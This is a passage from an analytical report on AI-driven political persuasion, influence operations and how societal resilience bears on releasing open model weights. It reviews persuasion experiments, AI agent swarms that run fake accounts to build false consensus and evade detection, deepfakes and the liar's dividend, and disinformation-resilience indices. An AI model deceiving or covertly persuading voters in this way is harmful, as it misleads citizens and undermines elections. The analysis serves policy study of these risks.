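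Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer contest between humans and machines in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

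When the team limited AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait as long as a human would need to type them, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A model may therefore persuade no better than a skilled person in a thread of short comments. But it can take part in thousands of threads at once, and an influence operation could hardly recruit enough champion debaters to do the same.

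The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An operator who wanted to affect an election would therefore do better to reach people shortly before it, or keep talking to them. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations preserve the effect or add to it.

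How much a message changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing required a name and an email address. Conversations with models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the share who signed by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

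| Experiment | Models | Participants | Effect soon afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Grok 3 | 76,977 in the UK | Up to 11.8 points on a policy scale for a standard model | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Several, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek | 2,306 in the US; others in Canada and Poland | 2–3 points on a candidate scale in the US | About a third after a month in the US |
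| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | 19,145 in the US | 20.3 points more people in favour of an immigration policy | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, April 2026 | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14,779 in the UK | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signing a petition | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 6,923 in the UK | 12.9 points on a policy scale | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

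The figures in the table are in different units, so 20.3 points more supporters can't be compared directly with a 12.9-point average shift in opinion. The comparisons with campaign videos and human experts tested only hosted models. The best evidence on how persuasive open-weight models can be still comes from Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

### Finding an audience outside the laboratory

All these experiments provided the AI with a person who would read and reply, whom a real propagandist would have to work to find. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) examined how hard that is in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In survey experiments with 10,417 people, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as campaign videos at getting people to accept a message. The team then tried to find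 an audience by advertising on Meta's platforms.

One advert offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 users it reached, 73 wrote at least two messages. If the chatbot lastingly persuaded 5% of those 73, a rate the researchers assumed from their earlier experiment, it would gain about four supporters for every 10,000 people who saw the advert.

The team estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how a campaign recruited people, while video adverts would cost $100. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, while the chatbot would keep its full effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts the team asked. Their median answer was 14%, which would put the video at about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The newer models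 that were about 50% more persuasive than campaign videos in 2025 would not close that gap.

An influence operation can also put fake people into existing conversations instead of advertising a political chatbot. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that posed as a human was no more persuasive than one that was identified as an AI, so the disguise adds little once somebody is listening, though it may help start the conversation. Some political campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, but it is unclear how many people reply for long enough to matter.

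Competing messages weaken the effect further. In most experiments, participants heard only one side, for a few uninterrupted minutes. As Vargiu and Nai point out, voters in a real campaign meet many contrasting messages and can ignore any of them. If both parties use equally good chatbots, the effects may largely cancel out. An operation that spreads a claim nobody else is discussing faces less competition but also gets less help reaching an audience.

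Exposure is also uneven. People tend to follow accounts they agree with, so propaganda often reaches those who already largely share its view. This is a serious obstacle to converting opponents, but less of one to getting supporters to act, as the petition experiments suggest. The people who attended the rival rallies in Houston in 2016 presumably did not need to change their opinions first.

### What happened in real elections

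The best field study of a foreign influence operation predates generative AI. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) examined the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation during the 2016 US election. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans several times during the election campaign and matched their answers to what had appeared in the feeds of the accounts they followed. They could then compare how opinions changed among people with more and less exposure to the Russian accounts.

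One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw far more of them than others did. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

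This is good evidence that one large campaign on one platform did not shift many of the votes often attributed to it. It cannot exclude a small effect, which could matter in a close election, and it does not cover Facebook or the Russian theft and publication of Democratic Party emails. Eady and colleagues also warned against concluding that the wider Russian effort had no effect on Americans' faith in their elections. Years of argument over whether Russia had decided the result may have damaged that faith more than the tweets did.

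Eight years later, experts expected generative AI to have a much larger effect. They warned that the 2024 presidential contest would be the "first AI election" and that deepfakes could flood voters' feeds, as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls. Soon after the vote, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result. It added that researchers had too little data on how such content affects voters. Its conclusion is therefore weaker than that of Eady and colleagues, who observed individual people.

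By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated adverts in the US midterms worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 during the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. The count shows how quickly American political advertisers adopted the technology, but not whether the adverts worked better than older kinds. It would also miss most covert foreign operations, which do not usually appear in records of political spending.

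Voters also came across AI when looking for information. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, cited by Xinhua, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. The Talarico video suggests how an operation might exploit this habit by planting a falsehood where chatbots will find it, though the method is not reliable. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently disputed well-known election conspiracies in tests by the Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material, so chatbots may resist old rumours better than new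 fakes.

Other pre-election evidence came from companies' threat reports, which *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) uses to trace changes in foreign tactics. These reports can show that an operation reached real outlets, as OpenAI's did for Bogus Bylines, but not what readers did next. Finding that out would take a study like the one on the 2016 election, which appeared more than six years after the vote.

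### Is the fear overstated?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, are among the leading sceptics. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they and Hugo Mercier argued that generative AI would do less harm than many people feared. In their view, producing more misinformation does not mean that people will see more of it, because there is already more than anyone could read. Demand limits how much is consumed, and it comes mainly from a small group of people who are often partisan or distrustful of institutions. They argued that better quality changes little, because crude fakes already satisfy that group and reliable news organisations can use the same tools. They also argued that AI by itself does not make it cheaper to get tailored messages to their intended audience.

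In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written after the many elections of 2024, Simon and Altay maintained that mass persuasion is hard with or without AI. People choose candidates for reasons such as party loyalty and the state of the economy, which a few posts rarely outweigh. The sceptics also worry that if people constantly hear that they can't believe anything they see, they may stop believing accurate news too.

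Given the large effects in conversation experiments, sceptics can no longer plausibly claim that political opinions hardly respond to argument. But the experiments support their view that attention is important. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their study of human experts that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness, so the number of people who see a message may matter more for mass persuasion than how good the message is.

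*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (*Science*, 2026), predicts that AI will change people's exposure to political messages. A swarm is a group of AI agents (programs that can plan and act with little supervision) that control many accounts and pursue a common goal. Each agent could keep its own personality and memory for months. Together they could map a community, join it, test which messages get a response and adjust without instructions. Unlike older bots, they would not all behave alike, which would make them harder to detect.

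The paper treats false consensus as a greater concern than any single persuasive message. People judge what is normal or acceptable partly by what others seem to think. If a dozen apparently unconnected members of a local group express the same view over several months, a real member may adopt it or stop objecting to it, even though no single post would have changed their mind. Swarms could also fill the web with material that future models would be trained on, as Dougan hopes to do with CopyCop.

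The sceptics' argument implies that swarms of fake accounts still need real people to listen to them. Evidence from known operations supports this. The Chinese operators got almost no response to their posts, and Rybar's most-read tweet came from an account that already had a large following. A thousand agents that mostly reply to one another would fail in the same way, at a lower cost.

Those who expect swarms to matter can answer that these operations are the wrong precedent. They relied on hurried employees who posted slogans, and the null result for 2016 concerns a campaign of the same generation. An agent has time to become a useful member of a group before it mentions politics, which could earn it the attention that troll farms failed to get. The conversation experiments do not test this either, since they mostly measure how one conversation with a stranger affects one person, while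 false consensus depends on many voices over a long time.

This answer identifies a real gap in the evidence but does not fill it. Schroeder and colleagues base their forecast on what agents can do, without a measured effect on an election, and the sceptics draw on campaigns that lacked such agents. The forecast depends most on whether automated accounts can win a following among real people and keep it after they turn to politics. Platforms could look for signs of this in their own data well before anyone could detect an effect on votes.

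## How resilience enters the risk of a release

An influence operation that fails in one country may succeed in another, where platforms remove fake accounts more slowly or fewer journalists check suspicious stories. The harm from publishing a model's weights would then depend on both the model and the society that faces the operations. How much the society matters depends on how one defines resilience and on whether the release gives operators anything they did not already have.

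### Present strength and the ability to improve

The academic use of "resilience" began in ecology, where it described a system's ability to absorb unexpected changes and still hold together. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that social scientists later applied the term to communities that cope with a disruption, learn from it and change their institutions. They stress that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. For example, good hospitals and a well-protected power grid don't keep a forged recording of a candidate from misleading voters.

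Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define resilience as the capacity to adapt, though they note that the word has other meanings. By adaptation they mean changes that reduce the expected harm from an AI capability without altering the capability or how widely available it is. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for a wider audience, compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. A society is resilient in this sense if it can repeatedly assess the risks, work out possible responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. Societies can be slow to do this; Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades after the harm was widely understood.

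Tse and colleagues instead use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to withstand AI-related harm and recover from it. This definition emphasises the defences a country has when a model is released. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists four functions that combine the two ideas. Resisting, absorbing and recovering depend on present strength, while adapting depends on the ability to improve.

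The definitions can rank the same countries in opposite orders. One country might have a public broadcaster that nearly everyone trusts but election rules that nobody has managed to update in thirty years. In its neighbour, forged recordings might have badly disrupted the last election, after which the election authority, the platforms and the main newspapers built a joint team to check suspicious material. The first country can probably withstand more today, but its neighbour has shown more capacity to adapt. Someone deciding whether to publish weights needs to know about both, because the release is permanent. Present strength matters most in the first months, and the ability to adapt matters more with each year the model stays in circulation.

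*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a society's vulnerability (background conditions that expose it to harm), its coping capacity (what it can do during a shock and just afterwards) and its adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term). It also describes a tension between coping and adapting, since coping preserves an existing system and adapting may require people to replace it. For example, a newsroom that accepts video as proof can cope with a convincing fake by checking later videos more carefully, but to adapt it may have to stop accepting video alone as proof.

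Gandhi and colleagues concede that vulnerability overlaps with coping capacity. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond at all, which would have been more precise, but decided this would be too hard to measure. Their assessment also records which policies exist on a given date and gives only limited evidence of how quickly a country could produce better ones. That speed matters because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, it is difficult to prepare for incidents nobody has foreseen.

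All of these definitions face a political objection. Simons and colleagues warn that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people downstream, who then have to "adjust". They note that technology companies already use the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. The objection has some force for open weights, since the developer gains users and reputation while election officials and newsrooms in other countries bear much of the cost of defence. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that developers bear only part of the potential harm, and that the benefits of resilience are so widely spread that each party tends to invest too little. But who ought to pay for the defences is a separate question from how much harm a release does when the defences are poor. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls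 on models, and a developer keeps its own duties even when others run media literacy programmes.

### From a published model to a damaged election

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Publishing weights is a decision about diffusion. They divide adaptation, which begins after diffusion, into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or costly, defence reduces the chance that such use causes an initial harm, and remedy limits the consequences of an initial harm. Election manipulation is one of their examples.

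| Step | What happens in the election example | What society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that produces convincing text, audio or video | Restrict the capability itself, which does not count as adaptation |
| Diffusion | The company publishes the weights | Restrict access, which does not count as adaptation either |
| Use | Someone fakes a recording of a candidate and posts it | Avoidance: criminal penalties for election interference, checks that a real person is behind each account |
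| Initial harm | Voters believe the recording, or believe a false claim about where to vote | Defence: public awareness campaigns, records of where a photo or video came from, detection tools, notes that correct posts |
| Impact | The result no longer reflects what voters want, trust in elections falls and unrest may follow | Remedy: impartial investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election |

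Avoidance can work by making operators fear punishment or by denying them something they need. Whether they fear punishment depends on who they are. A political consultant living in the target country may worry about prosecution, but the GRU officers behind CopyCop presumably do not. Denying them accounts affects both kinds of operator, as long as the platforms cooperate. Defence acts later and does not require anyone to catch the culprit, so a correction under a post works wherever its author is.

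Remedy covers the stage that Goldstein and colleagues set aside. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, but they recommend this only in extreme circumstances, with robust evidence of manipulation, and urge caution even then. Apart from the cost, there is good reason for caution, because if discovering a foreign campaign were enough to cancel a vote, operators could attack an election by arranging to be discovered. An investigation that both sides accept might do more good than a second vote, because it can show that a campaign existed but changed very little.

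Bengio and colleagues sort similar measures by their timing around a shock. Media literacy counts as resistance, live detection of synthetic content as absorption, corrections as recovery, and legal liability for those who spread undisclosed synthetic content as adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues would presumably call media literacy and detection defence, and liability avoidance, so the same law can appear in one list as a long-term reform and in the other as a deterrent. Sorting by timing works better for a forged recording that appears two days before a vote than for a network that posts every day for three years, because nobody can say when the network's shock began. The causal chain is more useful for a release decision because it shows where intervention is still possible after the weights are released.

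### A worked example

A simple formula shows why the same release could do more harm in one society than in another. It is the author's own, and the numbers are invented for illustration:

people misled = operations × share that break through × people reached × share persuaded × share not later corrected

An operation "breaks through" if it survives removal and finds an audience beyond its own fake accounts. Suppose each operation that breaks through reaches 100,000 people, and that releasing a capable model raises the number of operations aimed at each society from 20 to 30 a year.

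| | Strong society | Weak society |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operations that break through | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Share of people reached who are persuaded | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Share of those persuaded whom nobody later corrects | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average number misled per operation | 25 | 480 |
| Misled by 20 operations, before the release | 500 | 9,600 |
| Misled by 30 operations, after the release | 750 | 14,400 |
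| Added by the release | 250 | 4,800 |

The release causes about 19 times as many additional people to be misled in the weak society as in the other, because three smaller differences multiply. Operations there are four times as likely to break through, the audience is three times as easy to persuade, and false beliefs are 1.6 times as likely to last.

The weak society could offset the effect of the release by improving only its correction of false beliefs. If it corrected them as often as the strong society does, the 30 operations after the release would mislead 9,000 people, fewer than the 20 operations did before it. A developer who reported only the percentage increase in harm would miss this effect of resilience, because the release increases harm by 50% in both societies.

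Tse and colleagues present a similar idea without a formula. In their framework, a model's capability, the setting in which people deploy it and the people who might misuse it together determine how much risk its release creates, while resilience determines how much of that risk a society can safely absorb. A model can therefore be acceptable for one society but not another. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a calculation. The formula makes a calculation possible, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be. Whether 250 additional misled people a year is tolerable depends on what the country stands to gain from the model and how close its elections are.

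The formula simplifies how real societies behave. A story that spreads very widely attracts fact-checkers, so breaking through may make correction more likely. Weaknesses may also occur together, because a country with few journalists is likely to be slow both to notice a campaign and to correct it. A release could also change more than the number of operations. If the new model made messages a tenth more persuasive as well, the totals after the release would rise to 825 and 15,840.

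Defenders can use the model as well. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can strengthen resilience by letting people build local defences without depending on a central provider, though the overall risk falls only if the defences improve faster than the threat. Suppose newsrooms and platforms in the strong society used the new model to catch more campaigns, and the share that broke through fell from 5% to 3%. The 30 operations would then mislead 450 people, slightly fewer than before the release. A society with nobody to build or run such tools would face the additional operations without this protection.

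### Substitutes and the problem of the average

If operators already have another model that serves them just as well, they will run the same number of operations whether or not the developer publishes, so the release will not increase the number of people misled in either society. The weak society will still have about 19 times as many misled people as the strong one. That gap is a reason to improve the weak society's defences, but it does not justify withholding the model. Resilience affects the release decision only through the marginal risk, which is the harm that the release itself adds.

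In practice a substitute may arrive late, or reach some operators and not others. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)*, the security value of a restriction depends on how long it delays each actor, how useful the withheld capability would have been to that actor, and how many defenders receive access in the meantime. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after six months, withholding prevents about half a year of additional harm, or harm to 125 people in the strong society and 2,400 in the weak one. The additional harm from release again depends on resilience, but only for those six months.

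Operators also differ in the alternatives available to them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a release can narrow the gap between well-resourced and constrained actors while increasing total dangerous capability. So resilience should matter most when a release brings in new, poorly funded operators. There is little evidence about such operators.

Another difficulty is that published weights reach more and less resilient societies at the same time. A provider that hosts its model can try to block users in a given country, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a release reaches every kind of actor at once, from ordinary users to well-funded teams, but they compare the risk with what "a society" can absorb, without specifying which society the developer should consider.

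The two societies in the example average 2,525 additional misled people, which is far from the figure for either. That average also holds only if operators spread their efforts evenly. The release leads to 20 additional operations, ten against each society, which together mislead 5,050 people. If the operators noticed where they were succeeding and aimed all 20 at the weak society, they would mislead 9,600. The average resilience of the world's countries would be the same in both cases.

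Basing the decision on the most fragile society would rule out almost any release that adds to operators' abilities, because some country will always be unprepared. Adding up the harm across countries is more defensible, as long as the developer estimates it separately for each country and allows for operators choosing their targets. But the countries with the weakest defences may also have much to gain from open models. Bengio and colleagues warn that communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits without them. A developer that withheld a model to protect such a country would also be denying it the model's benefits, probably without asking anyone there.

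The risk of a release therefore depends on resilience only under fairly specific conditions. The release has to give some operators an ability they would otherwise lack, for long enough to matter, and those operators have to be able to reach societies that differ in how well they cope. Under these conditions, the risk could depend strongly on resilience. But a developer who publishes weights makes them available everywhere, so it can use this knowledge only to make a single decision for all societies.

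### The harm of disbelieving what is true

By the formula, a society in which nobody believed anything would be perfectly resilient, because the share persuaded would be zero. But that society would be in serious trouble, because no evidence could convince its citizens that a minister had taken bribes.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named part of this problem the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether this works in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving four politicians. Some then saw a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. In one version, the politician emphasized how hard it is to know what is true, and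 in another, the politician accused opponents.

When the scandal was reported in text, the two false claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no response. Even people who identified with the opposing party became more supportive. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the offensive remark, compared with 36% of those who saw one false claim and 35% of those who saw the other. The earlier experiments found no clear effect on belief, so this result is less certain than the effect on support.

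More reassuringly, false claims were largely ineffective against video, with a significant effect in only one of four comparisons. But Schiff and colleagues collected their last data in November 2022, when people had better grounds for trusting video than they do now, so this finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it. False claims also did not reduce general trust in the media compared with silence, though only 23% to 33% of people who saw no response trusted the media to begin with. The advantage of false claims over a plain denial was too small to be statistically significant, so part of the dividend may be what politicians have always gained by lying.

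A case from Sudan shows how the public can resist a false claim that a real recording is AI-generated, and why that resistance may not last. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a recording was AI-generated, but investigations showed it was authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes (2026)*, most commenters on his post rejected his explanation, and only 1.9% accepted it. Many thought AI could not yet produce the inside jokes and local slang in the recording. Others told him he was not important enough for anyone to fake. These commenters are not a cross-section of the public, and their reasoning was sound mainly because the technology was still limited. A model that can imitate local slang, and is cheap enough to make even minor politicians worth faking, would undermine both arguments.

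*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a reasonable viewer gives to a genuine recording being fake. If people think that one in twenty such recordings is fake, a politician has 5% deniability, and if they think that one in four is, it rises to 25%. Cameras that digitally sign what they record could remove the dividend for signed material. But once most genuine recordings are signed, people will become more suspicious of unsigned ones. This would harm witnesses whose phones cannot sign recordings, who may well live in the countries with the weakest defences.

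The liar's dividend depends on how common people believe fakes to be, and someone can benefit from it without anyone running an influence operation. Since people in most countries have already heard of deepfakes, releasing one more open model probably adds little, unless it makes a new kind of forgery believable. Resilience here has to include the ability to recognise true information as well as to reject false information. Public campaigns that only teach suspicion could improve a country's score on the formula while making this problem worse. Fact-checking may be a better approach, since Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that it can eliminate the politician's gain.

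### When the source is at home

The formula also implies that an operation has to avoid detection, which domestic politicians do not need to do. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released an advert in which a realistic AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered some of Talarico's most controversial statements. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that the advert drew on real remarks but altered some of the wording and left out context. Earlier that year a conservative nonprofit had released several AI-generated adverts attacking Talarico, according to *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). When the suspected Russian video about him appeared in October, Americans had already used AI to attribute to him words he had not said.

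An advert that a candidate openly pays for nearly always breaks through. If the share that breaks through is 1 in both societies, an operation misleads 500 people in the strong society and 2,400 in the weak one. The strong society's advantage shrinks from about 19 times to about five, because skill at finding and removing fake accounts no longer helps. Open weights probably matter less here too, because a campaign that puts its name on an advert has little need to hide from a model provider. It might still want an open model if the provider blocks imitations of real candidates.

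Many of the remaining defences are controlled by people with an interest in the result. New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI-generated advert by the Republican campaign for governor, alleging that it lacked a label, and the Republican candidate replied that it was satire. Walker describes a patchwork of state rules with essentially no federal law behind them. A country can be well defended against foreign operations and still have no agreed way to deal with those run by its own politicians. Where the government runs the campaign, the agencies that would investigate a foreign one may assist it.

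People can also suffer harm without believing anything false. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that footage of a public figure doing something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know it is synthetic. Under the formula, none of these viewers would count as misled, and a correction would give them no new information.

### Slow damage to institutions

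Some harm can't be seen by looking at any single campaign. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof (2026)* examines what could happen at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes. A commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order can say that someone cloned the voice. Raising this claim can be useful in the proceedings even if it doesn't convince the judges. If such claims became routine, trials that rely on phone footage could become slower and more expensive, even if the court never accepted a fake or rejected a genuine recording.

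*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* warns that disruption from AI may spread through society as a cascade of harms rather than as distinct events. This makes it hard to attribute the damage to a particular release. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often causes harm much less directly than smoking does, and even smoking's harms took a long time to establish. A developer could look for harm after every release, find none that it had clearly caused, and still have contributed to a decline that became visible ten years later.

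Such a decline would also change the numbers in the formula. If years of accusations left the weak society's fact-checkers and election officials less trusted, so that 90% of false beliefs went uncorrected instead of 80%, the same 30 operations would mislead 16,200 people instead of 14,400, even without a new model. Resilience measured on the day of a release would then overstate how well the country could cope later. Resilience could also grow, because a society with the capacity to adapt may learn from the first few campaigns. Schiff and colleagues tested only single claims of misinformation, and say the effect of repeated claims on trust in the media is still unknown.

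## Measuring resilience by the characteristics of a country

A developer that wants to take resilience into account needs a way to measure it. One common approach is to combine lasting characteristics that should protect a country from disinformation, such as a free press or good schools, into an index. This takes little effort and allows comparison of many countries, but it doesn't require observing how any of them copes with an actual influence operation.

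### How such an index works

Researchers first choose the conditions they think protect a country and find indicators for each. The indicators come in different units, such as percentages, test scores and expert ratings, so the researchers standardise them. They usually subtract the average for all countries from each country's value and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries differ. Suppose 30%, 50% and 70% of people in three countries trust the news. The average is 50, the standard deviation is 20, and the standardised scores are −1, 0 and 1. The researchers then decide how much weight to give each indicator, and rank the countries or sort them into groups.

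For much of the world, there is little evidence about which conditions to measure. Kont, Elving and colleagues (2024), in *What makes audiences resilient to disinformation?*, reviewed 95 studies and found twelve kinds of factors linked to people's resilience, including thinking styles, knowledge and trust. Most of the research came from the United States, and three-quarters of the samples came from crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Very little came from South America, Africa and large parts of Asia. Many of the studies also looked at individuals, so anyone who builds an index from them has to assume that what makes a person harder to fool also protects a country.

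### Seven conditions in Western democracies

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, focused on countries instead of individuals. They chose seven conditions from earlier research.

| Condition | Indicators | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Populist communication | Populist parties' vote share in 2018 and its change since 2008; populism in leaders' speeches | Populists often spread false claims and accuse the media of lying |
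| Polarisation | Expert ratings of how divided society is and how differently online outlets report major news | Partisans believe stories that suit their side and ignore fact-checks |
| Trust in news | Survey answers about trust in news overall and in the news people use themselves | Distrustful people turn to alternative sources |
| Strength of public broadcasters | Market share of public television; public revenue | Strong public broadcasters inform people and push commercial rivals to improve |
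| Shared media | Audience share of the most used outlets | People with common sources are more likely to see false claims challenged |
| Size of the online market | Number of internet users | A larger audience brings more advertising money to publishers of false stories |
| News on social media | Use of social media for news; sharing of news there | People often share stories without checking them |

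The researchers averaged the indicators for each condition and standardised the results. They expected populism, polarisation, market size and social media use to weaken resilience, so they reversed those scores to make higher scores always indicate more resilience.

Humprecht and colleagues then sorted the countries using cluster analysis. This method starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, until the researchers decide that another merger would combine very different countries. They stopped at three groups. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK formed the resilient group. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a "polarized" group with less trust and more populism. The United States was alone in the third group, as the most vulnerable country, with a huge market,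 weak public broadcasters and a fragmented audience. The study set out to cover 18 democracies, but France is missing from these groups.

Being in the resilient group doesn't guarantee that a country will resist disinformation. Humprecht and colleagues point out that disinformation was a major problem in Britain's Brexit campaign, even though many people there watch and trust the BBC.

To test the framework, the team used a survey that asked people whether they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. The seven conditions explained 83% of the differences between countries in reported exposure. Reported exposure was lower in countries with higher trust in news, less use of social media for news and a smaller market. Polarisation and shared media had the opposite relationship to exposure from the one expected, but neither result was statistically significant.

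The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because the study used seven conditions to explain differences among only 18 countries. Seven columns of random numbers would explain about 41% of those differences on average. The survey question is a bigger problem, since people who believe a false story won't report having seen one. When experts' ratings of how much governments and parties spread disinformation replaced the survey answers, the conditions explained 40%. Unless that figure is already adjusted for the number of conditions, it is about what random numbers would produce, although populism and social media use were significant predictors. The ratings also measure how much disinformation politicians spread rather than how well the public resists it.

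In a later study, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the US about their willingness to pass on disinformation. Heavy social media use, use of alternative media and support for populist parties weakened resilience across countries. Extreme political views weakened it only in some countries, and low education only in others. These results support part of the original framework but suggest that no single set of weights will suit every country.

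### When trust in the media is a weakness

In *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger (2025) applied the framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, mostly with data from before 2021. Poland had the highest trust in news of the four, which counted in its favour. But its governing party, Law and Justice, had taken over the state broadcaster, and by 2022 the country had fallen to its lowest ever position in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking.

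"Media capture" is political control over what the media report, which a government can achieve through ownership, censorship or pressure on journalists. A government can easily mislead people who trust the media it has captured, so their trust should count as a weakness. By the same logic, some of the distrust that lowered Czechia's and Slovakia's scores may have been healthy.

Measuring how many people share the same news source can mislead in the same way. About 60% of Hungarians got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded broadcaster that stressed its independence from the government. This large audience probably protected Hungary, but an equally large audience for a government-captured channel would have given the country the same score.

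Peißker and colleagues therefore added a measure of media capture and allowed it to change the effect of trust. They also added the strength of civil society and used a different source on populist parties. Hungary now came last and formed a separate group with Poland. Slovakia and Czechia joined Italy, Spain and Greece. Portugal moved from the polarised group to the most resilient one, probably because of the new indicators and the different set of countries rather than any sudden improvement in Portugal.

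The argument about captured media is convincing, but the statistics don't clearly support it. The new model explained 95% of the differences in reported exposure, but it had ten predictors for 20 countries, and ten random predictors would explain just over half. The result for trust also seems to contradict Peißker and colleagues' conclusion that high trust combined with media capture goes with more exposure to disinformation. In their scoring of media capture, a higher number means freer media. If the regression follows that coding, trust goes with much less reported exposure where the media are captured and makes almost no difference where they are free. The survey question may explain this, because someone who trusts a captured broadcaster is unlikely to report its false stories as false.

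Old data can also make a country look safer than it is. Slovakia did best of the four, but in 2024 its government closed the public broadcaster RTVS, which Slovaks had considered the most objective news source, and replaced it with a new broadcaster.

In *Beyond online disinformation*, Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz (2024) described four countries by their structural characteristics, their media and other institutions that spread knowledge, and their citizens' abilities. They noted that traditional media in many European countries spread disinformation, often under government direction. They concluded that Europe-wide strategies do not strengthen every country equally and that each country needs its own assessment.

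### The Media Literacy Index

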